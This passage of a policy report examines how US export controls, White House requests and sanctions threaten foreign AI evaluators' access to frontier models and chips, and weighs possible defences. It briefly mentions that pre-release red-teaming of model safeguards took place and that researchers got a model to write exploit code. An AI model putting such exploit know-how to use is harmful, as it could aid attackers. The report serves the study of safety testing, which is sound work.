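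According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited technologies essential to national security, and the government was worried about a possible jailbreak. Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only spoken evidence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to Amazon researchers who got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several of its older models could do the same. A Commerce spokesman gave a different account, saying the department had spent two weeks keeping America in the lead "while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026).

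On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to American organisations while Anthropic discussed foreign partners with the government, so officials still had a say in who received it after the formal controls ended.

AISI had helped attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the order, as Anthropic described it, made no exception for an ally's testers. An evaluator that had started case A on June 9 with 30 days to finish would have worked for four days, lost 18, and had eight left for the remaining 87 billion tokens. It would have needed nearly 11 billion a day instead of 3.3 billion. A willing developer could supply that, since even the lowest limit OpenAI set for the Hugging Face investigators allowed more than 57 billion a day, but the evaluator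 would need a contract that entitled it to catch up.

The order could also have affected American evaluators, because it applied to foreign nationals in the United States. Even if Anthropic had restored its account, a group such as METR might have had to keep some of its staff away from the model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order an escalation and advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality.

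### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 but did not give AISI access. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic did not explain why. Its announcement limited the model to a set of US organisations and mentioned talks with the US government about adding others (tbreak, 2026). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that nobody outside the United States had the model. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 that month, after months of talks, but did not get 5.1 either, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

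The British government pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. At that stage, the exclusion could have been one company's decision about one model.

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. It covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched two days earlier, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

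A senior US official told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra, unless American agencies had finished with Astra first. According to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, while the British government publicly stressed how closely it worked with Washington. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic did not immediately respond.

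The White House asked the companies to wait, and a wait could prevent AISI from testing a model before release just as a ban would. This would happen if American agencies used the full 30 days allowed by the June executive order and the developer then released the model immediately. AISI could still test Opus 5.5 after release as an ordinary customer, within Anthropic's usage rules, but it could not do the same with Mythos 5.1, which never went on general sale.

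The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the Trump administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). That month Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models but named only Gemini 4 Argon, The Indian Express reported. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so naming a Google model doesn't establish that AISI had their newest models again. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but he warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

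Since November, vetted security teams and life scientists have been able to apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic still decides which applicants to accept.

### What the loss of a model means for compute

All of these events concerned models. Nobody reported that AISI had lost any chips or cloud servers, and Isambard-AI could have kept running open-weight models throughout. The events therefore don't show that the US government would stop a shipment of GPUs to Britain. But an evaluator testing a closed model gets both permission to use it and the tokens from the same company, so it loses both if that company cuts it off.

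The June dispute led Anthropic to promise American government testers earlier access to its models, help from its staff and "a significant compute allocation" as the controls ended. It did not say how much compute, and it made no matching promise to other governments. If Anthropic keeps this promise, AISI could get the next model later than CAISI and have fewer tokens to test it with.

That would be an odd division of labour, because AISI has a far larger budget. According to TNW, Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" partly because AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected more models to be withheld. He thinks that Washington treats its lead in AI as a security asset and that a British plan that relies on AISI for more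 than two years isn't serious.

### Sanctions and the International Criminal Court

Sanctions have already affected ordinary computer services at a public body in Europe. In February 2025, President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. In May, the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

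Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court, but it acknowledged a process that ended in the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. It said it had been in touch with the court throughout. Both statements can be true, since one official can lose an account while the court keeps its service. It remains unclear whether Microsoft or the court carried out the disconnection.

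There is no sign that the US government has sanctioned an AI evaluator. If it sanctioned the head of a testing institute, the institute's cloud provider would have to work out which accounts it could still lawfully serve. If it sanctioned the institute itself, the institute would probably lose all its American suppliers, including the provider of the 64 chips in case B.

Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend or stop its cloud operations in Europe, as RUSI notes. The promise may not help if only one customer is sanctioned, because Microsoft could cut off that customer and keep the rest of its European business running. A lawsuit also takes time, and Anthropic disagreed with the June order but complied the same day.

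The EU's blocking statute of 1996 prohibits compliance with certain American sanctions. Telekom Deutschland, a telephone company, cut off an Iranian bank's German branch after the United States restored sanctions on Iran. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the statute could void such a termination, unless keeping the customer would expose the supplier to disproportionate losses. The statute covers only the American laws on its list, which mainly concern Cuba and Iran. An evaluator cut off under other sanctions or export controls would first have to persuade the EU to add those laws to the list.

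### What the November chip rule changes

American export controls have long covered the sale of advanced chips to China, but the Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the customer received no goods, software or technology. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 departs from that advice, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It is aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. Foreign buyers face different requirements depending on where they are and whom they serve:

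| Foreign buyer | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| A data centre in an allied country such as Britain | No new licence based on its location, but suppliers need information about its customers |
| A buyer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence for advanced chips, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the US and the supplier files monthly reports |
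| A buyer in the United Arab Emirates | A licence, unless the deal involves only preapproved organisations |
| A data centre anywhere that gives restricted companies large amounts of computing power | A licence, which existing data centres must get within 90 days |

The restricted companies are those with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. "Large" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of a chip's power. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The 64 chips in case B are less than 9% of the limit. But the department adds up all restricted companies' use at a data centre and any linked sites, so a small Chinese customer could still push a provider over the limit.

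The rule should have little effect on British evaluators. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that data centres in allied countries can still get American chips. A British evaluator that studies a Chinese open-weight model for its own purposes isn't providing computing power to a Chinese company. The position of an auditor hired by a Chinese developer is less certain, because the rule also covers computing power used "for" a restricted company. The examples in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) involve training models for such companies or providing models to them, rather than auditing their models.

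Singapore's government, by contrast, would need an American licence to build its own Isambard-AI with advanced American chips. An American cloud company could import the same chips into Singapore without a licence, which gives Singapore a reason to rent from an American supplier even though owning the machine would make it more independent. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Nothing suggests that Britain is a candidate, but a licence requirement imposed in 2027 would come at a bad time for the £750 million machine due to open in 2028.

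The rule also removes a Biden-era control on the export of model weights. This may not reassure foreign evaluators much, because the government had promised not to enforce the Biden-era rules before it issued the June order.

Courts might not uphold all of the new rule. WilmerHale points out that the department had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one, and that Congress has not passed it.

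### Protecting the supply from a foreign veto

Governments have several possible defences, and most of them protect only one of the two test cases:

| Response | Case A: closed model | Case B: open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already on home soil | Only for grading transcripts and hosting the test network | Yes |
| Several suppliers | No, because only the developer has the weights | Partly, because one government can restrict many of them |
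| A licence exemption for safety testing | Yes, if the developer is willing | Only for buying or renting chips |
| An agreement between governments | Yes, if developers make matching promises | Yes, for future chips |
| Tests run in the US for a foreign evaluator | Yes, with some loss of independence | Rarely needed |

#### Chips at home and several suppliers

An evaluator with chips at home can continue with case B after a foreign government stops new shipments. It should also keep copies of the open-weight models it may want to test, in case the hosting site removes them. A trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an inexpensive disk. Nvidia's gift to British researchers would offer less protection, because an American company would still be paying.

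Even in their own countries, foreign owners of American chips are subject to some American law. A foreign data centre needs permission from Washington if it changes how it uses its chips and starts serving restricted companies above a set limit, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). For Isambard-AI, that limit is roughly a seventh of the machine, and a British safety study wouldn't come close to it.

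Buying from several chip makers gives Britain little protection against American restrictions, because a single rule could cover AMD, Intel and Nvidia. A European cloud company with chips already installed would be a better choice than an American one, but Telekom Deutschland's behaviour suggests that a European company with business in America may also be wary of serving a sanctioned customer.

If an evaluator can't get a closed model, the closest substitute for a second supplier is another developer's model. AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 but could still test GPT-6 Astra, so its programme continued. RUSI mentions that a group of British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, plans to build a "fully sovereign" advanced model. Such a model might reduce Britain's dependence on American AI, but evaluators couldn't learn what Mythos can do by testing it.

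#### An exemption for safety testing

Under the November rule, data centres need no licence for computing power they use only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement. The Commerce Department could write a similar exemption for approved evaluators in allied countries and apply it to models as well as chips.

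June's events suggest that such an exemption would have to include separate accounts for AISI's testers, with their identities checked in advance. Anthropic cut off everyone because it couldn't tell foreigners from Americans. If the testers had used separate, verified accounts, Anthropic could have kept those open under an exemption while it closed the rest. For case A, the exemption would need to last at least until the test ended.

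An exemption removes a ban but doesn't oblige the developer to supply anything. It also doesn't protect against a private request from the White House, because such a request doesn't involve a licence.

#### Agreements between governments

Governments could agree in advance when each side may make such requests. In April 2024, Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on testing advanced AI together, but it did not prevent the request in September 2026. A more useful agreement for case A would let both countries' institutes start testing on the same day, with 3.3 billion tokens a day for each. For case B, each government could promise to let through chips that the other had already ordered and to give several months' notice of any new restriction.

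A treaty between two governments can't by itself make Anthropic deliver tokens, so the developers would have to make matching promises. The United States could turn the treaty into a legal duty for American companies, but Britain can do much less from abroad.

A broad international agreement looks unlikely for now. In September Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a single set of global principles for AI, and Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", Business Standard reported. A two-country deal on testing would require much less agreement, and Britain could offer AISI's skill at breaking safeguards in return. CAISI could use AISI's results without paying for the work. But any deal would probably let either side withdraw for reasons of national security, the reason Washington gave for the June order.

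#### Tests on American soil

If the US government won't let a model be used abroad, AISI could send its test to CAISI, its US counterpart. CAISI staff would run the 200 tasks in case A and return the transcripts, and AISI could pay for the tokens.

AISI would have to hand over its secret test questions and trust CAISI to run them properly. It would also find it harder to change the test halfway through, which matters in adversarial work because testers use what they learn from each failed attack to plan the next one. And CAISI, which has stopped publishing its own research, might not let AISI publish the results. The two governments would have some legitimate reasons to withhold details, since a transcript of a successful attack could help criminals or rival developers.

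AISI's staff could instead travel to the United States and run the test themselves. Under an order like the one in June, each of them would need individual permission, because that order barred foreign nationals from using the models even inside the United States.
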